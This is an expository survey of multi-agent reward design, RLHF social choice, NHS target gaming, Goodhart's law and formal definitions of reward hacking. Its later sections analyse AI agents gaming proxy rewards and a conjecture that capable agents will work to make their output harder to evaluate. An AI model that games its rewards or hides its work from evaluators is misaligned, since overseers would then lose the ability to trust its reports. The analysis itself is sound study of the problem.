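In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained five agents in Cleanup, a game where an agent can't pick apples while cleaning the river. In one set of runs, each agent's training reward was its own reward plus η times the sum of the other agents' rewards. The team tried values of η from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best.

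These agents collected more in total than agents trained on their own rewards. But in every solution the search found with a total above 20, at least one agent received nothing. Some agents apparently never picked an apple, as one would expect if they had specialised in cleaning.

This is a fault if each agent works for a different person, because some of those people get no apples. If one designer gets all the apples, having some agents clean full-time is an efficient division of labour.

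Jaques and colleagues found a similar problem in Harvest, a game where apples grow back faster when more of them are left nearby. In some runs one agent never learned to pick apples, and the total rose because one fewer agent was depleting the field. The team excluded those runs. As an alternative, they multiplied the total by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone receives the same. For the three outcomes above, this gives 9.3 for A, 15 for B and 14.7 for C, so B narrowly ranks first, as it does under the minimum.

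### Penalising unequal rewards

A designer can also put a concern for equality into each agent's own reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain human behaviour:

U_i = r_i − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

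The sums run over the other N − 1 agents, and r_i is agent i's reward from the game. The first penalty grows as other agents' rewards rise above agent i's, and the second grows as agent i's reward rises above theirs. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare them to envy and guilt. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave the strongest results, agent 1's utility in outcome A is 20 − 0.95, or 19.05. For each of the other two agents, it is 1 − 47.5, or −46.5.

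In a game with many steps, agents pick apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at each step would mean little. The team instead compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, and let every agent see everyone's total. They tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Agents could also fine each other, which reduced the fining agent's reward by 1 and the fined agent's by 50.

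Guilt worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total was high. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent could make harvesting sustainable by fining agents that took too much. If such an agent has α = 5 and is 10 behind one of the other four, its envy penalty is 12.5, and it can remove that penalty with a fine that lowers its own reward by 1. The fines wasted a large share of what the group gained. Jaques and colleagues later listed the best totals for inequity-averse agents as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for ordinary agents.

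When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. This supports their explanation that inequity aversion works as an early warning. The harm from overharvesting arrives late and is hard to trace to its cause, while the gap between agents' rewards appears immediately.

The ten-agent example shows why guilt works only if enough agents have it. An overuser is always 4 ahead of each restrained agent. If k of the other nine overuse, an agent that joins them gains 3 and loses 4β(9 − k)/9 to guilt. At β = 1, that loss is 4 if nobody else overuses and 3.1 if two others do, so the agent holds back. If three others overuse, the loss is 2.7, and the agent joins in. Universal overuse remains an equilibrium however large β is, because nobody is then ahead. A plain charge above 3 deters an agent from overusing however many others do. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty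 agents as "quite exploitable".

Envy can also lead agents to reduce inequality by making someone worse off and nobody better off. An agent with α = 5 that receives 6 while one other receives 20 has a utility of −29, so it would rather everyone had 5. In a small two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that removed the richer player's remaining apples, even though they gained none themselves.

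*Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2018) adjusts each agent's reward without comparing agents, so no agent has to see another's rewards. It multiplies each agent's reward by a factor that shrinks as that agent's recent rewards add up. In one version, further rewards count for nothing once the recent total passes a threshold. When one agent could move twice as fast as the other, this left more apples for the slower one. It made little difference when apples were scarce, because the faster agent rarely collected enough to reach the threshold. The team intended this, but it would not suit a designer who worries most about weaker agents when resources are scarce.

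### Balancing self-interest, the total and fairness

More recent methods combine several aims explicitly. *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, gives each agent an objective with three parts: its own reward, the group's average reward, and a fairness term equal to the negative variance of rewards across agents. The second and third parts each have their own weight.

With the weights the team used, 1 for the average and 0.1 for fairness, the two group terms add up to −0.7 for outcome A, 5 for B and 5.5 for C. C therefore scores highest, but a fairness weight below about 0.018 would favour A and one above about 0.21 would favour B. Squaring also makes the result depend on the units. If all payoffs were ten times larger, B would score highest under the same weights, whereas changing the units for all agents together never changes which outcome has the highest sum, minimum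 or product.

Dong and colleagues train one shared policy for the average and another for fairness, rather than maximising this combination directly. They then penalise each agent for the squared distance between its own policy's parameters and the shared ones. Agents may opt out. A second version has no central policy, and agents exchange parameters or training signals within local groups.

In Cleanup and Harvest, with three or five agents, both versions reached higher totals than the reward-based methods Dong and colleagues compared them with, including inequity aversion. Both also spread rewards about as evenly as an earlier version with compulsory membership. A baseline built on the minimum failed to learn an efficient policy, which is consistent with the concern that the minimum gives a learner too little information. In three simpler resource games, agents that opted out earned less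 than those that took part, so joining was in their interest. In one of these games, which had a single resource, some rival methods shared rewards more evenly. Dong and colleagues leave open how to measure the risk that others exploit the participants.

*Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, examines how individual rewards change while a group is still learning. In its two-player example, an algorithm that optimizes the summed reward reaches a high total, but player 1's reward rises and falls along the way. The paper's alternative adjusts the direction of each learning step, which keeps player 1 near its highest reward while the total grows.

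The rewards' different scales probably explain much of this neglect. Player 1's reward is a sine function, so it lies between −1 and 1, while player 2's exceeds 100 in part of the region the players can explore. Player 1's reward therefore has little influence on an algorithm that adds the two. Rescaling the rewards would be a simpler remedy to try first, unless the difference in scale reflects a real difference in what is at stake.

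### Learning the objective from people's comparisons

A designer can ask people what they prefer instead of writing a welfare function. Developers of language models do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Finally, they train the language model to raise the score minus a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

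The procedure treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a single correct score. If people want different things, fitting the score amounts to holding an election. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should therefore choose the electorate and the voting rule deliberately. Developers have often recruited annotators through platforms such as Mechanical Turk. They could instead draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or have the affected people elect representatives.

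*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Borda rule as the voting rule that developers use by default. When comparisons are unlimited and each answer can take any score, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say it rewards blandness.

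The rule is also sensitive to duplicates. Suppose Y appears twice in the election with 23 voters, and voters split evenly between the copies. Z now has 35 points and each copy of Y has 35.5, so Y wins even though no voter's preferences have changed. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the winner can depend on how many paraphrases of each answer are in the sample.

Some developers first replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces a different rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. In the same election, X, Y and Z each win one contest, so they tie.

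### How far comparisons can lead from average welfare

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility these methods can lose. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that a user prefers x to y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))), where b sets how reliably choices follow utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. This definition assumes that the sum of utilities is the right welfare function and that users' 0-to-1 scales are comparable.

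Some loss is unavoidable, because comparisons understate strong preferences. Suppose b = 10 and 32% of users have a utility of 1 for answer a and 0 for every other answer. The other 68% have a utility of 0 for a and 0.1 for each other answer. The minority almost always choose a, while the majority choose against it 73% of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons overall. Every other pair also ties. But a's average utility is 0.32, while each other answer's is only 0.07. If each user makes one comparison, no method can tell which answer is a, however many users take part. As the majority's preference becomes weaker and the group sizes adjust to keep the ties, the ratio of a's average utility to that of any other answer approaches 5. In general, the unavoidable distortion is about b/2.

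Standard training on human feedback can do much worse because it limits how far the model can drift from the original. Suppose, again with b = 10, that nearly all users have a utility of 1 for answer c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b′, while two in 10,000 have a utility of 1 for b′ and 0 for the rest. Almost every comparison involves c, but the original model almost never produces c, and the limit can prevent training from changing that. In practice, this leaves only a and b′. Both lose to c nearly every time, but b′ wins slightly more often because of the minority who prefer it. If direct comparisons of a with b′ are rare enough, b′ gets the higher score and the trained model produces it almost exclusively, although the average utility of a is 500 times that of b′.

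Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with b, and without bound if the pairs users see are not drawn independently. Without the limit on drift, the distortion lies between roughly b and a multiple of b². These are theoretical worst cases. The exponential example relies on users comparing answers that the original model rarely gives, and the team leaves open how bad the loss can be when the compared answers match those the model usually gives.

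Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, about b/2, with or without the limit on drift. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, instead of fitting a score. Such a policy is an equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model. In the election with 23 voters, it gives answer Y with probability 7/11, X with probability 3/11 and Z, the Borda winner, with probability 1/11. Conitzer and colleagues think such variety may be an advantage on controversial questions, where any single answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side.

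## How to turn a stated priority into a measurement

The sum, the minimum and the product all combine payoffs that somebody has already measured, but most collective priorities start as a sentence, such as "patients should be seen promptly and treated well". To turn that sentence into a number, someone has to make several decisions, each of which leaves something out: what the words mean, which quantities will represent them, which patients and dates to count, who will report the data, and what result counts as success.

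In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe how the government managed the English National Health Service (NHS) in the early 2000s. It set targets for about 600 organisations, called trusts, and published an annual star rating for each. Managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal, and the regime became known as "targets and terror".

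### From a sentence to a target

Measuring "promptly" requires choosing when the wait starts. An English patient who needed a planned operation saw a family doctor, waited for a specialist, and then waited again for admission to hospital. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) studies the target for the second wait, which was more politically sensitive. A patient could have a short second wait after a long first one, so meeting this target did not guarantee prompt treatment overall.

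"Treated well" is even vaguer. It could mean surviving, recovering fully or being treated courteously, and the word "and" doesn't specify how much delay to accept for better care. Manheim (2020) points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that when the people setting a goal disagree about it, there may be no metric that suits them all. He thinks a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than no metric.

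The choice of indicators left out most of what remained of "treated well". Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between dials, which measure performance directly, and tin openers, which only show where to investigate. Waiting times looked like dials. For quality, the NHS had crude death rates and readmission rates, which depend heavily on how ill patients were to begin with. Risk-adjusted death rates were available for only a few procedures, such as adult heart surgery. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives the general reason for such gaps: contracts leave out whatever the parties cannot observe, or cannot prove to an enforcer at a reasonable cost.

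The next step is to define the population that the measurement covers. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies (Category A) within eight minutes. But some trusts put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in Category A and others more than 50%, so the same percentage described very different groups of patients. At one large hospital, the target for eye clinics covered new appointments but not follow-ups. The hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. That count is probably too low.

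The time window a measurement covers also matters. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. Some hospitals also kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit. This wait did not count, and the ambulances could not answer other calls in the meantime.

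The trusts being rated supplied much of the data themselves. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes. In 2004/05, official figures showed 96% of A&E patients being seen within the four-hour limit, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly. Patients may misremember, but Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit that could have shown which figure was more accurate.

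Finally, a target turns a range of results into success or failure. Under an eight-minute target, an ambulance that arrives after eight minutes and one second counts the same as one that arrives after twenty minutes, and a trust gains nothing by beating the limit. If officials base next year's target on this year's result, a trust that does too well also gets a harder target. For the same reason, a wise Soviet factory manager would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%. The English government avoided part of this problem for planned operations by announcing years of reductions in advance. The maximum wait for admission was 18 months in 2000 and was due to reach six months by the end of 2005, however well hospitals did in between.

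The star ratings then combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score per trust. That score could hide a dangerously poor clinical service in a three-star trust or an excellent one in a trust with no stars.

### What the English targets achieved

The reported gains were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in A&E fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using it. Before the star ratings, some ambulance trusts reached only 40% of Category A calls within eight minutes; by early 2003 the worst reached nearly 70%. In March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list for planned admission in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had adopted the English regime.

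When a trust meets its target, a minister cannot tell from that alone how it did so. The trust may have improved across the board, or it may have improved what the government measures by letting other services decline. It may have met the letter of the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or it may have falsified the figures. Bevan and Hood found examples of the last three and concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

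Propper and colleagues could answer more of that question because they could compare England with Scotland. They took the change in English waits after the targets came in and subtracted the change in Scottish waits over the same period, which removes anything that affected both countries equally. By this estimate, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. English hospitals treated more planned patients, and the team found no decline in emergency care. Hospitals did manipulate the lists by suspending or removing patients, but the team found no sign that this harmed patients' health, and some measures of quality improved.

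The size of the gain depends on the data. OHE (2016), a seminar summary from the Office of Health Economics, reports that the share of English waits lasting over six months fell by six or seven percentage points and converged on the Scottish level, whereas the official figures for waits over a year show England far ahead of Scotland. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that the comparison changes depending on whether the data are published or unpublished, but that long waits in England fell relative to Scotland in both cases.

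I think this establishes that waits really fell and makes widespread damage to care unlikely. It doesn't rule out serious harm in particular places. According to OHE, the quality measures were death and readmission rates, which don't count a patient who goes blind after a cancelled eye appointment.

### Why leaving something out can do active harm

One might expect an unmeasured priority to carry on as before while the measured one improves. This fails when the two compete for the same time. Suppose a clinic has ten hours of staff time and spends s hours on speed and the other 10 − s on quality. Its purpose is the product of the two:

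s(10 − s)

Multiplying the hours spent on speed by the hours spent on quality suits a case where prompt but useless care and excellent care that never arrives are both worth nothing. If the staff split ten hours evenly, the product is 5 × 5 = 25. If the clinic rewards only speed, they spend all ten hours on it and the product is 0. Staff who divided their hours at random would average about 16.7, so the clinic would do better with no metric than with this one.

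The harm from omitting quality depends on how speed and quality combine. If the purpose were the sum of the hours spent on each, every division would give 10 and omitting quality would do no harm. Speed can also improve quality, as when an early diagnosis makes a disease easier to treat. In such cases, rewarding speed also produces some quality.

### When weaker incentives are better

Holmström and Milgrom worked out what an employer should do about this in 1991. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests covered, and preferred a fixed wage.

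In a two-task version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into speed and t₂ into quality. The employer sees only a noisy measure of each, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of b₁ per unit of measured speed and b₂ per unit of measured quality. If the measurement errors are independent, the employer and worker together gain

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(b₁²σ₁² + b₂²σ₂²)

B is the benefit to the employer and C is the cost of the effort to the worker. The last term is the cost of making the worker's pay depend on luck, where r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the measurement errors. The fixed wage drops out because it only moves money between the employer and the worker.

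The worker chooses efforts to maximise b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂). Because the cost depends only on total effort, the worker always spends the next hour on the task with the higher bonus. An employer who wants both tasks done must therefore set b₁ = b₂. If nobody can measure quality, b₂ must be 0, so b₁ must be 0 too. A fixed wage is then best even if speed is easy to measure and the worker responds strongly to bonuses.

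The same logic applies in less extreme cases, where the employer can measure quality but only with a lot of noise. A high bonus for quality then makes pay depend heavily on chance, so the best common bonus is low, and the bonus for speed is low too, even if speed is measured perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom show more generally that incentives for one activity become less desirable as performance in competing activities becomes harder to measure.

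A fixed wage works only if people do some useful work without a bonus, as teachers and nurses usually do. A software agent trained only on its reward would learn nothing if every bonus were set to zero. If an agent learned useful behaviour earlier, weak further training can preserve some of it. Risk aversion matters less for software, but Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer who cannot observe the full benefit B faces the same distortion even with a worker who is indifferent to risk.

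Another solution is to divide the tasks between jobs. In the model, it is better to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another, with weak ones. If one member of the clinic's staff can work only on speed for five hours and another only on quality for five, a bonus for speed cannot take time away from quality. A designer of software agents could divide the work in the same way if speed and quality are separable, but they often aren't, because the agent that answers a question quickly might otherwise have spent time checking the answer.

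### Theorems about incomplete objectives

AI designers face the clinic's problem whenever they score an agent's output. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) distinguishes the true quality of a piece of research, which nobody can compute, from the evaluator's score, which the agents optimise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimising such a proxy must eventually leave people worse off.

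Their model describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility U increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value, and limited resources prevent them all from rising indefinitely. A robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and it increases the proxy's value step by step as far as it can.

The first theorem is that if the robot settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This is why the clinic's staff end up spending no time on quality.

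Reaching the floor isn't always a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem concerns cases where the floor is intolerable. It assumes that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The assumption is also necessary, because without it the guarantee of harm fails for some proxy and some path the robot could take.

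A small example shows what the floor does. Suppose speed s and quality q can add up to at most 10, either may be negative, and

U = −e^(−s) − e^(−q)

so that each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. An even split gives a utility of about −0.01. If the robot maximises speed and quality can fall to 0, utility drops to −1. If quality can fall to −3, it drops to −20, and if it can fall to −10, to about −22,000.

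Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Four attributes count equally toward utility (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes and the other two fall to 0, utility ends at about 14. In their simulation, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

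The theorem describes the long-run outcome of an optimiser that never stops. It does not establish how soon the harm begins, and a designer may avoid the harm by halting the robot early or changing the proxy.

### Reward hacking under finite evaluation

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmström and Milgrom's idea to AI agents. Their first result rests on four assumptions: quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its total effort is limited. They also assume diminishing returns to effort in each dimension. The "equilibrium" is one agent's best division of its effort and, unlike a Nash equilibrium, involves no other agents.

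The agent partly shares the designer's aims. If w is the true weight of a dimension and r is its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as though the weight were

gr + (1 − g)w for a dimension that the evaluation covers, and (1 − g)w for one that it omits.

Here g, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent. Wang and Huang call it λ, but this reference uses λ for the penalty weight. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the omitted dimensions and that the outcome is worse than the best attainable.

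How much worse the result is depends on g. Suppose speed and quality matter equally, each yields the square root of the hours spent on it, and the evaluation covers only speed, with a weight of 1. At g = 0.5, the agent splits its ten hours 8 to 2 and loses about 5% of the best attainable value. At g = 0.9, it spends 9.9 hours on speed and loses 23%. The proof shows that some distortion is unavoidable, but that distortion may be small.

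Wang and Huang's proof requires that the evaluation fail to cover some dimensions of quality, meaning that it gives them no weight at all. They present this assumption as an evaluation having fewer dimensions than quality does, and argue that a single overall score is therefore the worst case. But a single score that equaled the designer's true objective would cause no distortion. A human judge who reads a whole answer and gives it one mark may take account of every dimension, if imperfectly.

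Their proposed early-warning measure also has a flaw. The measure is the weight the agent gives a dimension divided by that dimension's true weight, and they claim that the agent overinvests in a measured dimension whenever this ratio exceeds 1. Suppose three equally valuable dimensions have ratios of 1.05, 5.5 and 0.5, with square-root returns. The agent gives the first only about 3.5% of its effort, although a third would be best, because nearly all of it goes to the second. The ratios are informative only when compared with one another.

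A second result concerns agents that use tools. It also assumes that pairs of tools create new ways to fail, so the number of quality dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions and a hundred create at least 5,050. A team that can evaluate five dimensions per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. The share covered therefore tends to zero unless the number of dimensions the team can evaluate grows as fast as the number of pairs. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion must grow as tools are added, but that depends on how much the uncovered dimensions matter. Thousands of rare, harmless interactions could go unchecked with little effect.

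Wang and Huang present two further claims as conjectures. The first is that beyond some level of capability, an agent will start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. The second is that near this threshold, a more capable agent could leave its designer worse off. Both also assume that evaluation gets no better, and may get worse, as agents become more capable. The argument for a threshold relies on a step they have not verified. They leave experiments on the proven results and an extension to several agents for later work.

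### When an imperfect metric helps

Incomplete metrics may still be worth using, because the alternative is usually unaided judgement, which can also neglect something important. Suppose the clinic's staff care about the product of speed and quality, but dislike working on speed enough to subtract 4 per hour from what they maximise. They then maximise s(10 − s) − 4s and spend only three hours on speed. A bonus of b per hour of speed adds bs to what they maximise. The table compares them with staff who need no correction.

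| Bonus per hour of speed | Hours on speed, balanced staff | Product | Hours on speed, staff who dislike it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 7 | 21 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| 14 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The metric omits quality in every case. Even so, a bonus of 4 gives the reluctant staff the best possible result, and any bonus below 8 gives them a better result than no bonus. For the balanced staff, any bonus makes the result worse.

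A third theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalizes this. It ranks attributes by how much utility a small increase adds relative to the resources it uses, and puts the highest-ranking ones in the proxy. Near the starting point, improving such a proxy also improves utility. When the clinic spends three hours on speed and seven on quality, another hour adds more utility if spent on speed, so the designer should reward speed. That advantage disappears once the hours are evenly split, and the designer should then change the metric or stop optimizing.

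The theorem holds only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only when doing so serves the proxy. A wasteful robot could destroy a lot of quality for a tiny gain in speed, and the only safe choice against the worst such robot is to switch it off at once. Hospitals that falsify their figures come close to this case, because the reported number improves without any benefit to the patient.

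Evidence from the NHS partly fits this defence. Propper and colleagues suggest that targets can work where people widely agree that performance needs to improve, because staff may rally around a shared mission or give up work that matters more to them than to patients. Scotland came closest in this case to relying on unaided judgement, since it had a professionally led system and set waiting limits without strong sanctions. England reduced long waits by more than Scotland did.

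The pressure in England was strong, though, with managers' jobs at risk. It more likely worked because waits were so long to begin with. When patients wait 18 months for an operation, hospitals may be able to shorten the wait considerably before sacrificing much else. The eye clinic seems to have had no such room, and each extra appointment for a new patient left less time for patients already under treatment.

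## How agents meet a metric and defeat its purpose

An English hospital met its target for new eye patients by postponing existing patients' appointments, and some of those patients went blind. Social scientists described this way of meeting a metric while defeating its purpose long before designers of software agents encountered it.

### Goodhart and Campbell

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it "for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that prices rise faster after one type of bank deposit grows, so it restricts those deposits. Savers move their money elsewhere, and the restricted deposits stop predicting prices. This can happen without anyone cheating. The claim is better known in a later, broader form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a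 good measure."

The psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with cheating. He argued that the more a society bases its decisions on a number, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more the number will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the law and similar claims were never formally stated, and that people now use their names for several different failures. They distinguish four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

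### Four ways a metric and a goal come apart

Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. Let the metric M equal the goal G plus an error. Whoever picks the highest M picks partly for a high G and partly for a large positive error. Suppose an employer tests job candidates, and that ability and test error follow independent bell curves of equal width. Candidates who score 20 points above average are only 10 points above average in ability, on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how large the errors tend to be can allow for them.

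Rare but enormous errors in a metric are especially dangerous. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true scores between 0 and 100, and a computer fault adds 1,000 points to ten of them at random. Those ten then get the highest scores, though on average they are no better than any other ten chosen at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the outcome can be even worse if very large errors are common enough compared with very good outcomes. Among the top values of the metric M, a higher M then goes with a lower value of the true goal G. The effect is weak when the errors follow a bell curve.

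Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. The machine in the earlier example has a benefit of 10x − x²/2, which rises from 0 to 32 as its level x goes from 0 to 4. A manager who has seen only those levels might use x as the metric for benefit. An agent that pushes x to 20 brings the benefit back to 0. The same formula holds at every level here, but the manager saw only part of the range. Sometimes the relationship itself changes at a boundary. Wind speed changes with height differently in the lowest layer of the atmosphere than it does above it, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up.

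In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the metric, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but a model that learns to write longer answers adds length without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a company that uses a model of wind speed to site its windmills. If the company builds enough windmills in one area, they slow the wind, and the model no longer applies there.

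Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. In the best-known example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The manipulation can also be subtler. Suppose a regulator ranks projects by their true value plus an error that depends on presentation. A contractor with a stake in half of the projects improves the presentation of only those. They then fill the top of the ranking, even though they are no better than the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider adversarial Goodhart the variant closest to what Campbell described. It can also build on the other three variants, for example when an agent deliberately pushes a system into a range where the regulator's metric fails.

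### A formal definition of reward hacking

When the metric is a training reward, people usually call gaming it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term a formal basis by asking when a higher proxy reward could go with a lower true reward. The proxy is the reward the agent learns from, and the true reward scores what the designer wants. Write J₁(π) for the expected total proxy reward under a policy π, and J₂(π) for the expected total true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the agent could follow some pair of policies π and π′ for which

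J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A move from π to π′ then looks like progress but is a loss. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

One example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the robot's reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | A choice the proxy gets wrong |
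|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | prefers the attic to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | prefers the attic and bedroom together to the kitchen |

A proxy can therefore still be safe if it leaves out a room or the differences between rooms, as long as what it omits never outweighs what it measures.

The two safe proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also decide by tossing a coin. Under the values in the first row, a robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The first robot has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

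Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can follow any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because the same argument applies within that group. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, though the designer still has to find it.

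This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write a reward for one narrow task and leave out all other human concerns. But the definition is strict, and Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find it. The definition also counts harmless cases, in which a policy has a low proxy reward and a high true one. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might miss a policy that solves climate change, which nobody would call hacking. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. A hackable reward also need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

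*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by what the agent actually does. The definition assumes a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. Under this kind of test, the clinic's bonus of 4 per hour of speed was harmless for the reluctant staff, because it raised the product of speed and quality from 21 to 25. A reward for speed alone fails the test, because it took the balanced staff from 25 to 0.

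### What several agents add

When there are several agents, each can score well on its own metric while the group does badly. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could do well harms its own results because of what other agents do. It describes five kinds of failure, only some of which require anyone to intend harm.

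In accidental steering, agents jointly push a system past a point that none of them would have reached alone. Suppose ten fishing fleets each try to raise their own catch, and the fish population collapses if the total catch exceeds 85 tonnes. The fleets start at 8 tonnes each, or 80 in total. One fleet could catch 9 tonnes without harm, but if all ten do, the total reaches 90 and the population collapses. Each fleet's metric still rises by a tonne, because it measures only that fleet's catch.

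Even very simple agents can meet a metric and defeat its purpose. Manheim mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one program always charges 1.3 times its rival's price and the other 0.99 times. Both programs keep their target ratios, but each round multiplies both prices by about 1.29, so a $30 book costs about $32 million after 55 rounds.

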